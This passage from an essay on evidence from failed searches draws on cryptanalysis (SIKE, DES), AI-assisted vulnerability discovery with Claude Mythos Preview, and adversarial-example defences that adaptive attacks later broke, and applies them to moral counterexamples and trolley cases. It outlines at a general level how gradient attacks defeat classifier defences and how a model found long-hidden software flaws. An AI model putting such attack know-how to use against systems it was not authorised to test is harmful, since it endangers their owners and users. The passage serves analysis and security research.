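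- **Estimation.** Fifteen small models gave rough estimates of quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

These studies compare models two at a time or look only at models that erred, but b depends on how often all the searchers miss the same principle, which pairwise figures cannot determine. For example, suppose two groups of three searchers examine the same four false principles. In the first group, all three searchers miss the first principle, and each also misses a different one that the other two find. In the second group, all three find the first principle, and each pair misses a different one that the third searcher finds. In both groups, each searcher misses two principles and each pair has one miss in common. But one false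 principle survives the first group's search, and none survives the second's.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures how often every model in a large pool is wrong at once. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that statistical models based on pairwise correlations predicted. All the models tested failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate science questions. On the science questions, they were more likely to fail together when they had to produce an answer than when they could choose from a list. This is worrying because a searcher has to produce its own cases.

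If b were as low as 5.2%, the Bayes factor could be at most about 19, and at 12.7% it could be at most about 8. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has shown that moral blind spots are as common as mathematical ones. The mathematics figure also rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

Unlike an exam, a search for counterexamples succeeds if just one searcher does. On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. So a group of models may well contain one that proposes the right case, but the group may throw that case out if it decides by majority which cases count.

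### Do models also reason alike about morality?

*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models generally reached the same ethical decisions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) found a similar result with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the newer models emphasised fairness and reducing harm in five standard problems, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Both papers suggest that the models may agree because they were trained on much the same text, but neither could test this because companies do not publish training details. The second paper is descriptive and includes no statistical measure of agreement.

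Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to human annotators and three leading models. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of humans 88%. The gap was much larger for their reasons. When people or models judged an everyday action wrong, they chose from a list of ten principles to explain why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two models' choices averaged 0.69, against 0.42 for two humans and 0.35 for a human and a model. Three models looking for exceptions may therefore concentrate on the same few considerations more than three people would.

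Other studies found more variety. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave dozens of models 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two people or groups. The models varied considerably in how much they justified their choices by results rather than by duties and rights. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the values models stress differ systematically between companies, although its sample was small.

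None of this measures b. When models agree on a moral verdict, they may all be right, and without an answer key nobody can tell their shared errors from their shared successes. The safest conclusion is that three models count as fewer than three independent judges, but nobody knows how many fewer.

### Which differences between searchers help

The best evidence on what makes mistakes less alike comes from programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. Changing the model reduced the overlap in failures the most, changing the language reduced it a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement expected if failures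 were independent, and voting among programs from a mix of models achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Philosophers often look for counterexamples in similarly extreme situations.

The kind of prompt may matter, though. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models caught most errors in proofs when researchers combined prompts with different checking strategies. Telling a searcher to check promises made under threat, then promises to the dead, probably helps more than telling it to be creative. The proof-checking prompts also led models to reject up to 37% of correct proofs, and such errors lower the Bayes factor.

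Changing the method also helps somewhat. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way less often if the models had written them in different formal languages. The rate of matching errors fell from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another.

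Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for why models miss the same cases, but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues found only a modest extra overlap between models from the same company, and the study of rough estimates found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. Using models from several companies therefore removes only part of the problem. Adding people to the group may remove more, if the low correlation among human forecasters carries over to ethics, which nobody has established.

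None of these experiments isolated the effect of discipline, culture or incentive. Knight and Leveson's programmers included graduates in biology, astronomy and management science, and still made many of the same mistakes, but the experiment did not compare disciplines. Plausibly, an anthropologist would think of cases that a philosopher would not, and people would more readily notice flaws in a principle that harms them than in one that harms those with less power. Paying critics to refute a principle should make them search harder, which raises d, but it lowers b only if it also leads them to look in different places.

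## What "no known attacks" has been worth in cryptography and software

Cryptographers judge ciphers much as philosophers judge moral principles. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable, so its designers publish it and other people try to break it. If able people fail for long enough, banks and governments start to rely on it. The claim that a cipher is secure works like a principle without exceptions, because one successful attack refutes it. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), the mathematician Jeffrey Hoffstein says that however long people have tried, you may wake up tomorrow and find that somebody has a new method.

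The value of surviving attacks is easier to check in cryptography than in ethics, because some cryptographic schemes survived for years and were then publicly broken. We can look back and judge how much evidence of security those years had provided.

### The rise and fall of SIKE

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line. Each person takes a secret walk through an enormous network, whose points are mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and publishes where the walk ended. An eavesdropper would have to work out the route. Jao and De Feo hoped this would be too hard even for a quantum computer large enough to break the public-key systems then in use. A version of their scheme called SIKE entered the competition that NIST, the US standards agency, opened in 2017 to find replacements for those systems.

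By 2021 SIKE had reached the competition's third round, and Costello, in *The Case for SIKE*, made the argument for adopting it. He belonged to the SIKE team and warned readers of his "strong partisan bias". The first of his ten points, under the heading "A decade unscathed", compared SIKE's first ten years with those of older problems on which people had built cryptography:

| Problem | Proposed | What attackers achieved in the first decade |
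|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms | 1976 | Within three years, a method that would have broken the sizes first suggested |
| Factoring large numbers | 1978 | Three much better factoring methods |
| McEliece's system, based on error-correcting codes | 1978 | Several attacks, one of which cut the work about 2,000-fold |
| NTRU, based on lattices | 1996 | Within a year, an attack that forced its designers to use larger keys |
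| SIKE's network problem | 2011 | No progress |

Daniel Bernstein, a prominent cryptographer, had remarked in 2020 that only three of the 26 submissions then in the competition had lost no security. SIKE was one of the three, though its newness scared him. Costello answered that a problem's age matters less than how long people have failed to make progress on it. He wrote that anyone scared of a problem that had lost no security in ten years should be terrified of one half as old that already had.

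The estimates had even moved in SIKE's favour. Researchers showed that the best known attack needed an impossible amount of memory, so a realistic attacker would take longer than the designers had assumed. In response, the SIKE team made its keys smaller. In June 2021 Microsoft offered prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two miniature versions of the scheme. Costello explained that a real breakthrough should make them easy to break.

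NIST advanced SIKE, which is built on the 2011 protocol SIDH, to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru reported in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that they had broken it. Their program solved the $50,000 challenge in about six minutes on a single processor core. It broke the smallest full-sized version in 62 minutes and the largest in under 21 hours. Costello's paper had estimated that the best known attack on the smallest version would take about 2^117 steps, even for an attacker with far more memory than exists on Earth.

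The forum user Doge Protocol (2022) reported the attack to NIST's public discussion list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao replied fourteen minutes later that the result was legitimate and congratulated the attackers. He mentioned a possible repair, which Costello had already described, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Eleven days later, another cryptographer told the list about a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too. The SIKE team has since posted a notice on its *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation* page that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used".

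### What the ten years had tested

According to Quanta Magazine, Decru was trying to extend SIDH to improve another kind of cryptography, and when that failed he noticed that his approach might work as an attack. He and Castryck searched the literature and found a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about surfaces that can be built from pairs of elliptic curves. Once they saw that it applied, the attack took them a day or two. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on such surfaces, told the magazine, "shame on me for not thinking about it".

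Ars Technica asked Jao why the weakness was found so late. He answered that somebody could have noticed it at any time, because the mathematics dated from the 1990s and 2000s, and that many cryptographers, himself included, do not know as much mathematics as they should (reposted on a security forum by Kev, *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*). The cryptographer Jonathan Katz suspected that fewer than fifty people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography that the attack required (quoted in StatNano, 2022).

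So SIKE had survived a decade of attention, but very few of the people studying it could have found the flaw. In 2021 Costello estimated that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the idea behind the rival lattice problem than the idea behind SIKE's. He treated this as an obstacle to SIKE's adoption, but it was also a reason to discount its clean record. He counted it as a strength that every specialist agreed on the best known attack, but they would also agree if they had all searched in the same place.

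The earlier attacks also covered less than "a decade unscathed" suggests. Castryck and Decru (2023) listed them when presenting their work at a conference. One kind was general-purpose search, which uses nothing specific to SIKE. A second worked only when the two secret walks had very different lengths, which SIKE's do not. A third worked against people who reused a key without checking the messages they received, and SIKE had a safeguard against that.

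The scheme also requires each person to publish extra information about the walk, called the auxiliary points. Hiroshi Onuki (小貫 2022, *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*) distinguished two problems. In the first, an attacker sees only where the walk began and ended, and nobody had solved it. In the second, the attacker also sees the auxiliary points. SIKE depended on this second problem, which Castryck and Decru solved. Much of the work behind Costello's estimates had measured general-purpose search, which ignores the auxiliary points.

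The attacks on unequal walks and on reused keys had been warnings, because both exploited the auxiliary points. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) notes that these points had always been a concern. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had tried several ways of attacking SIKE itself and published their failures. They concluded that the attack on unequal walks was extremely unlikely to carry over to SIKE. They may well have been right, since a different attack succeeded, but Costello cited their paper as evidence in SIKE's favour because it showed that "smart people" had been trying to break it.

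By July 2022 Martindale herself was working with Luciano Maino on ideas close to Castryck and Decru's. The resulting paper, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, describes the discovery as independent, but a footnote explains that Maino had been collaborating with Castryck and Decru on a related project. Two teams found the flaw within weeks of each other, apparently because a few people who knew each other had started to use the right mathematics rather than because the flaw had become easy to find.

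A moral principle can be in SIKE's position. Suppose people have found exceptions to "never lie to a stranger" and "never lie to an official", and in every exception the listener is threatening somebody. Nobody has found an exception to "never lie to a friend", but people have only tested it with lies about birthday presents and haircuts. The exceptions to the other two principles show that the next search should include friends who make threats.

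### The problems that lasted

Some problems have lasted much longer than SIKE under much heavier attack, so SIKE does not show that a clean record is worth nothing. Katz (2022), in *The NIST Process for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, finds it amazing that factoring is still hard for ordinary computers more than forty years after cryptographers began to rely on it, and says the same of discrete logarithms in certain settings.

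Attacks on these problems did improve. Costello recounts that the inventors of RSA, the system based on factoring, thought in 1978 that a number of about 80 digits gave moderate security and one of about 200 digits a margin for future progress. Mathematicians then found a series of better methods and eventually factored a number of more than 230 digits. Users moved to longer numbers, which still protect against every published method for an ordinary computer. However, Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor quickly.

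This record seems to be better evidence than SIKE's, although it contains more bad news. The people who attacked factoring came at it from several directions and kept finding real weaknesses, so they were evidently capable of finding them. Before 2022, nobody who attacked SIKE's own problem had found anything, which was consistent with a very strong scheme but also with a search that could not detect the flaw. Similarly, critics who have forced three sensible amendments to a moral principle have at least shown that they can find problems. The count of failed searches restarts with each amendment, but the critics' earlier successes make it more plausible that their later searches were good.

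Partial attacks can also be the first sign that a scheme will be broken completely. The signature scheme Rainbow reached the third round of the same competition, and Ward Beullens of IBM found an attack that Costello in 2021 called a significant blow. In early 2022 Beullens broke Rainbow completely with a weekend of computing. People pick factoring as an example because it survived. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman also published a public-key system in 1978, based on a puzzle about filling a knapsack, and Adi Shamir broke it within a few years.

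NIST's competition gives a fairer sample because the agency chose its candidates before anyone knew which would last. Fifteen schemes entered the third round in 2020, after two rounds of public attack had eliminated dozens of others. By August 2022 cryptographers had broken at least two of the fifteen, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. One of those two was among the three submissions that Bernstein had called unscathed in 2020. Anyone who had given every third-round scheme a 95% chance of being sound would have expected fewer than one to be broken. Fifteen is a small number, and some of the schemes were deliberately adventurous, so this isn't a failure rate for cryptography in general.

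### Searches that outsiders cannot see

Sometimes the most capable searchers have already looked for attacks and kept their findings secret. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency had been involved in the design, and nobody explained how IBM had chosen the cipher's central tables, so critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, which easily broke several other ciphers. Against DES it was barely better in practice than trying one key after another.

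Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, explained in 1994 why DES resisted differential cryptanalysis. The designers had known of the method since 1974, had chosen DES's substitution tables to resist it, and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. For some fifteen years, outside researchers had tried to break DES without one of the best tools for attacking it. Their failure was therefore weak evidence of how well DES would resist that tool. An outsider in 1985 could not have known whether the designers had protected DES against a secret method or the NSA had one that worked.

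The designers' secret test did not cover every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another method, which worked somewhat better than the one they had tested for, and the tables had no special protection against it. Critics had complained since the 1970s that the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

Professional rules may resemble DES in this respect. If a hospital wrote its rule on deceiving patients after twenty years of difficult cases, an outsider who can't think of an exception in an afternoon has learned very little about whether the rule is sound. The drafting committee's files would be much better evidence, provided that they list the cases the rule had to pass.

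Prize contests are another kind of search that outsiders can't observe. In the 1990s, companies often offered money to anyone who could break their product, then advertised that nobody had. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in a 1998 essay, *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, that this proved little. The company writes the rules and may exclude the attacks a criminal would use. Nobody knows who took part or how hard they tried, and the prize is usually too small to interest people with the skill to win it.

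The SIKE challenges were much fairer than the contests Schneier had in mind, since the scheme was public and $50,000 is a serious prize. But the larger challenge went unsolved for more than thirteen months, even though it contained a flaw that a single processor core could exploit in minutes, and the people who solved it had started from a different project. A winning entry in such a contest would show that something was wrong, but the lack of one adds evidence of security only if someone with the right idea was likely to enter. A philosopher who offered a prize for a counterexample to his own theory would face all these problems, and he would also be the one deciding whether anybody had won.

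### Old flaws in well-tested software

There are now figures on what it takes to find a software flaw that everyone else has missed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected organisations because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they searched widely used programs for security flaws with the model. They gave it a program with its source code, asked it in a short paragraph to find a flaw, and left it to work. They ran many copies at once and told each to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise the copies might have found the same flaw hundreds of times.

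Two of the results concern programs that people had every reason to think well tested:

- **OpenBSD.** This operating system is known mainly for its security. The model found a flaw, 27 years old, that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings as well.
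- **FFmpeg.** A great many video services depend on this program. The model found a flaw 16 years old, which Carlini and colleagues do not consider critical. Several hundred runs, at a cost of roughly $10,000, also turned up other flaws in the program.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a flaw if one existed. Someone who gave up after a hundred failed runs, having spent about $2,000, would have a Bayes factor of only 1.1 in favour of there being no such flaw. A thousand failed runs would give a factor of 2.7, and about three thousand would give 20.

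FFmpeg shows how little a large number of tests can mean. Researchers had tested it for years by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, and had written entire papers on fuzzing video software. They still missed a flaw that appears only when a file has far more of a certain component than any ordinary video does. Presumably the random files hardly ever came close to that number. People who read the code also missed the flaw.

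A clean record can also lose its value quickly when a better searcher arrives. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of about 7,000 points where data enters them. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program in this test, while Mythos Preview gained full control of ten, all with the latest security fixes installed.

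All this is Anthropic's account of its own product. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie call the published examples a highlight reel and object that Anthropic has not said how often the model raised false alarms. They expect it to do worse on software unlike its training material, such as the programs inside medical devices. They also report that a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. A flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it, so this doesn't prove that the smaller models would have found the flaws unaided. But if they could have, the flaws had lasted because nobody had searched the right files patiently, and the software's earlier record of no known flaws was even weaker evidence that it was secure.

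### What carries over to moral principles

The main difference between these cases and ethics is that a computer can check a break. Anyone who doubted Castryck and Decru could run their program and see whether it recovered the secret key. Sutherland planned to do so in front of an audience two days after the paper appeared. Many software flaws are as easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool detects these without false alarms. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were real.

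Jao, who had more to lose than almost anyone, could accept the result within minutes of its reaching the forum because running a program could show that the attack worked. Cryptographers therefore hardly have to worry about the third of the four explanations of survival, that the judges dismissed a good case. Kant heard the case of the murderer at the door and kept his principle, and nobody could run a program to show him that he was wrong. It is much harder to say what makes a moral verdict count against a principle.

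SIKE is therefore a sobering comparison for ethics, because its survival misled people even though the judging was nearly perfect. The shared blind spot was entirely in the search. Suppose a moral principle also had a blind spot only in the search, with b at 0.2 and a ceiling of 5 on the Bayes factor. If the judges would also dismiss every good case against one in ten of the false principles that searchers can reach, b would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the ceiling would fall to about 3.6.

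Even in software, where a tool can show that a program misuses memory, people have to decide how much the error matters. Expert reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Where they disagreed, nobody can show who was right as firmly as one can show that a program crashed. The same is always true of moral judgments, on which people usually agree less.

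Counterexamples to moral principles may be easier to find than attacks on cryptosystems, because more people can look for them and they have had more than two thousand years to do so. Perhaps fifty people knew enough of both the mathematics and the cryptography to find the attack on SIKE, whereas anyone who has lent something can understand why you shouldn't return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. However, some moral counterexamples probably depend on knowledge that few philosophers have, such as what deception does to a dying patient. A nurse's memoir could contain one that no philosopher has read, just as Kani's theorem was in print for years before cryptographers used it to break SIKE.

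Cryptographers can also usually measure how much a partial attack weakens a system. If a method makes a system 2,000 times easier to break, the designers can work out how much longer the keys must be. A defender of a moral principle can add an exception or retreat to a narrower principle, but has no comparable way to measure how much safety remains. Searchers can still adopt the habit of studying attacks that nearly worked. When a case makes judges hesitate before siding with the principle, a searcher can change one more fact and ask again, as cryptographers do when they try to extend a partial attack.

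Cryptographers keep much better records of their failures than philosophers do. Martindale and Panny published the approaches that had not worked, and Carlini and colleagues reported the number of runs and the cost. Philosophers rarely publish a case that turned out to fit the principle, so a reader cannot tell whether critics considered a kind of case and found no problem or never considered it. A search with language models could easily fix this, because a program can save every case it proposes and every reason for rejecting one.

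A record of failed attacks is useful only if people consider what the searches could have found. In 2021 Costello had most of the relevant facts, including the partial attacks and the doubts about the auxiliary points, but he asked how long SIKE had gone without being weakened. Sorting the failed attacks by whether they used the auxiliary points would have shown that the best estimates of SIKE's strength came from attacks that did not use them. Someone who defends a principle against lying can do the same with a log of ten thousand cases. They can count how many involved a threat, a child, a dying patient or a promise of secrecy, then search for counterexamples of any kind the log doesn't include.

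## Robustness that holds only for the attacks tried

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "lorry". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier now gets it wrong. An attacker can make one from almost any picture if the classifier has no defence.

Researchers have published many defences, and they usually report each one's robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attack has tried to alter each of them within a stated limit. In a common version of the test, the attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A cipher's long public record shows only that nobody has broken it yet, but with robust accuracy we can compare what the designers measured with what a better attack finds later, and so see how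 far the first search misled them.

Most attacks work in small steps. An attacker who has the program can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The attack lightens or darkens each pixel slightly according to that calculation, recalculates, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven interfered with the attacker's calculation, for instance by rounding off pixel values or adding randomness. The pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attack no longer found them. Athalye and colleagues got around the interference, defeating six of the seven defences completely and one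 partly.

One of the six defenses resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They dismissed as computationally impossible a stronger attack that would cover many more of the random sizes. Athalye and colleagues averaged the attacker's calculation over the random sizes, and accuracy fell to zero.

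Both defences that held up used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples until it gets them right. Their designers had claimed less. Under attack, one was 47% accurate and the other about 15%.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Few designers tried one on their own defences in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then re-examined thirteen recent defences and found all of them weaker than their designers had claimed. The researchers had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not because they were easy to break, and they published every result. They needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it.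 A critic who tests every principle about honesty with Constant's murderer at the door is also reusing an old attack without adapting it.

Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defenses to hold. It gave each category its own detector, which rejected pictures that did not seem to belong there. Its designers had written an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong categories at once, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the category that the classifier wrongly chooses. A better-aimed attack cut the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought they could not reduce accuracy much further, partly because running the attack for longer lowered it by only another 1%, but they noted that without a proof any such judgment rests on the attacks tried.

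### Where testing stands now

Most designers now run AutoAttack, an automatic set of four attacks that the main public ranking of defences relies on. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the test cannot show which. The ranking also depends on how much the attacks may change each input. When the researchers varied this limit, 17 of 20 defences on one standard image set moved by at least five places.

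A fixed test also works poorly on defences that its designers did not foresee. Some newer defences add spare categories, which the program converts back to the right answer. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), the standard attacks push pictures into these spare categories, where they do no harm, so tests that use them greatly overrate the defence.

Other defences use an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares three evaluations of the best known one. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy, a later evaluation found 46.84%, and a third, which removed the benefit of randomness, found 16.8%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two such defences under an attack designed for them, which alters a picture's broad features instead of its fine detail. It also proposes a new defence of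 this type that does much better against that attack, but the older defences also did well against the attacks in use when they were introduced.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still effective, but that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and that training against one type of alteration does not protect against others. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models.

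One way to check an attack is to plant a flaw on purpose and see whether the attack finds it, which scientists call a positive control. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the last layer of a defended classifier so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the designers' own tests on it. The tests found the planted flaw only 60% of the time. On the real defence, the standard attack had cut accuracy from 89% to 62%, while an attack designed for that defence cut it to 11%. The standard attack therefore found only about a third of the real flaws that the stronger one found. This suggests that the 60% figure overstates how well the tests find real flaws, perhaps because planted flaws are easier to find.

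*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence from AI agents, which were set to attack 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 taken from research code. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences, while another broke 54% and 21%. Choosing between them by their results on the exercises would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the research defences. Agents have improved a lot since then, and some of the 51 defences may be sound. "Always return what you have borrowed" is also a teaching exercise, and a search that refutes it may have a much lower detection rate on a principle that able people still defend.

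Searchers can also overstate the weaknesses they find. Zhang and colleagues first published an inflated result because a bug let their attack alter pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount. One of the defence's designers found the error. A proposed moral counterexample can fail in the same way if it lies outside the cases that the principle claims to cover.

### Proof within a small region

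Some defences come with a proof that no alteration within a stated size will change the answer, which researchers call certified robustness. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first exact guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to each.
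2. The classifier labels every copy, and the program gives the commonest label as its answer.
3. A small alteration to the picture shifts the noisy copies only a little, so it can change only a limited share of the labels. If the commonest label has a big enough lead, no alteration of that size can overturn it.

The guaranteed radius is R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). σ is the strength of the noise, p and q are the shares of noisy copies given the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. On this scale, changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum has size 1. The shares are estimated from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

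The certified region is small. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports a classifier that was provably right on 56% of pictures in a large standard collection for any change smaller than about 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of the usual size, a change of 0.5 moves each colour value by a third of one step on a 255-step scale. Attack tests on the same collection commonly allow each value to move four steps. In 2026 certified radii were still typically smaller than changes that people cannot see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

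A certificate rules out every successful alteration within its radius, including those nobody has thought of, but not larger ones. A record of failed attacks covers a larger region, but it rules out only the attacks somebody tried.

Moral principles have no certificates of this type. A change to an image that is too small to see doesn't alter the right label, so the proof only has to show that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the region. In ethics, one small change can alter the right verdict, as the lender's madness does in the counterexample to Cephalus.

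The nearest equivalent is a rule that depends on a short list of facts. Suppose a hospital's rule on telling patients bad news depends only on whether the patient is competent, whether she has asked, and whether the news would endanger her life. These facts combine in eight ways, and a committee can judge every one. The check is complete as long as no other fact matters, such as whether she has asked her daughter to decide for her.

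### Testing again after a revision

In 2024 a leading security conference accepted a defence called SABRE, which its designers said was three times as robust as its best rival. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reports that he changed one line of their code and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers added a step that rounded off pixel values, and he defeated that with one more line. They revised the program again, and he broke it the same day. For the fourth version he reversed the direction of the attack's steps, which left accuracy at 4%. The designers told him that SABRE was meant to resist only the attacks considered in their paper.

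This is Carlini's own account, but his code is public. He also co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 studies and the one on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. If so few people design so many of the attacks, a defence may be unbroken only because none of them has attacked it yet.

Athalye and colleagues' rule for such cases is that after any modification, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version. The same rule applies to moral principles, and the trolley cases show why. Kamm (2024) explains in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that philosophers construct these cases like experiments, both to test principles and to revise them. A case that prompted a revision cannot then test the revised principle, as with Polemarchus's narrowed rule.

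Take the rule that killing one person to save five is always wrong (rule A), and suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people:

- **Switch.** A bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most judges allow this, so rule A fails.
- **Bridge.** The only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most judges forbid this.

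A defender can revise rule A into rule B, which says that killing one to save five is wrong if and only if harming the one is the means of saving the five. This is the core of the doctrine of double effect, which predates the trolley cases by centuries. In Switch, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, but on the bridge, the plan works only if the man's body stops the trolley.

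Judith Jarvis Thomson then proposed Loop. *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* (Pruss 2022) describes it as a case where the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would kill them from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. The plan now needs the body. Thomson thought turning the trolley was still permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly matter, and concluded that we should give up the doctrine.

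Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, describes how Kamm revised it instead. Kamm distinguishes doing something because an effect will occur from doing it in order that the effect occurs. Suppose you give a party to have fun, but would not bother if you had to clean up alone. You know that your guests will feel indebted and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel so. Similarly, the bystander in Loop turns the trolley away from the five because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him. The revised principle (rule C) is that killing one to save five is wrong if, and only if, one acts in order that the one be harmed.

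Rule C gives the accepted verdict on all three trolley cases. So does a quite different rule, that killing one person to save five is wrong unless one does it by diverting an existing threat (rule D). The three cases therefore give us no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

Someone who read rule C in order to attack it would notice that it permits any killing that is merely a side effect of saving five, whether or not a trolley is involved. Philippa Foot described such a killing in 1967. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes will kill another patient who cannot be moved. His death does not help save the five, so rules B and C both allow it, but Foot thought it plainly wrong.

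| Killing one to save five is wrong | Switch | Bridge | Loop | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| B: if and only if the harm is the means | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |
| C: if and only if one acts in order that the one be harmed | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |
| D: unless one diverts an existing threat | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong |
| Verdict that many philosophers accept | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong |

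A critic who kept drawing new track layouts might never have thought of the gas case. A defender of rule C can drop the words "and only if", so that the rule forbids some killings and leaves the rest undecided. The gas case then no longer refutes the rule, but the rule also no longer implies that turning the trolley in Switch is allowed, which is the verdict that prompted the first revision.

Both revisions also depend on the verdicts that prompted them. In Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, respondents split about evenly on a case modelled on Loop. According to *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023), Thomson later decided that turning the trolley is wrong even in the ordinary case. If her later view is right, Switch was never a counterexample to rule A, and B and C were unnecessary revisions.

 

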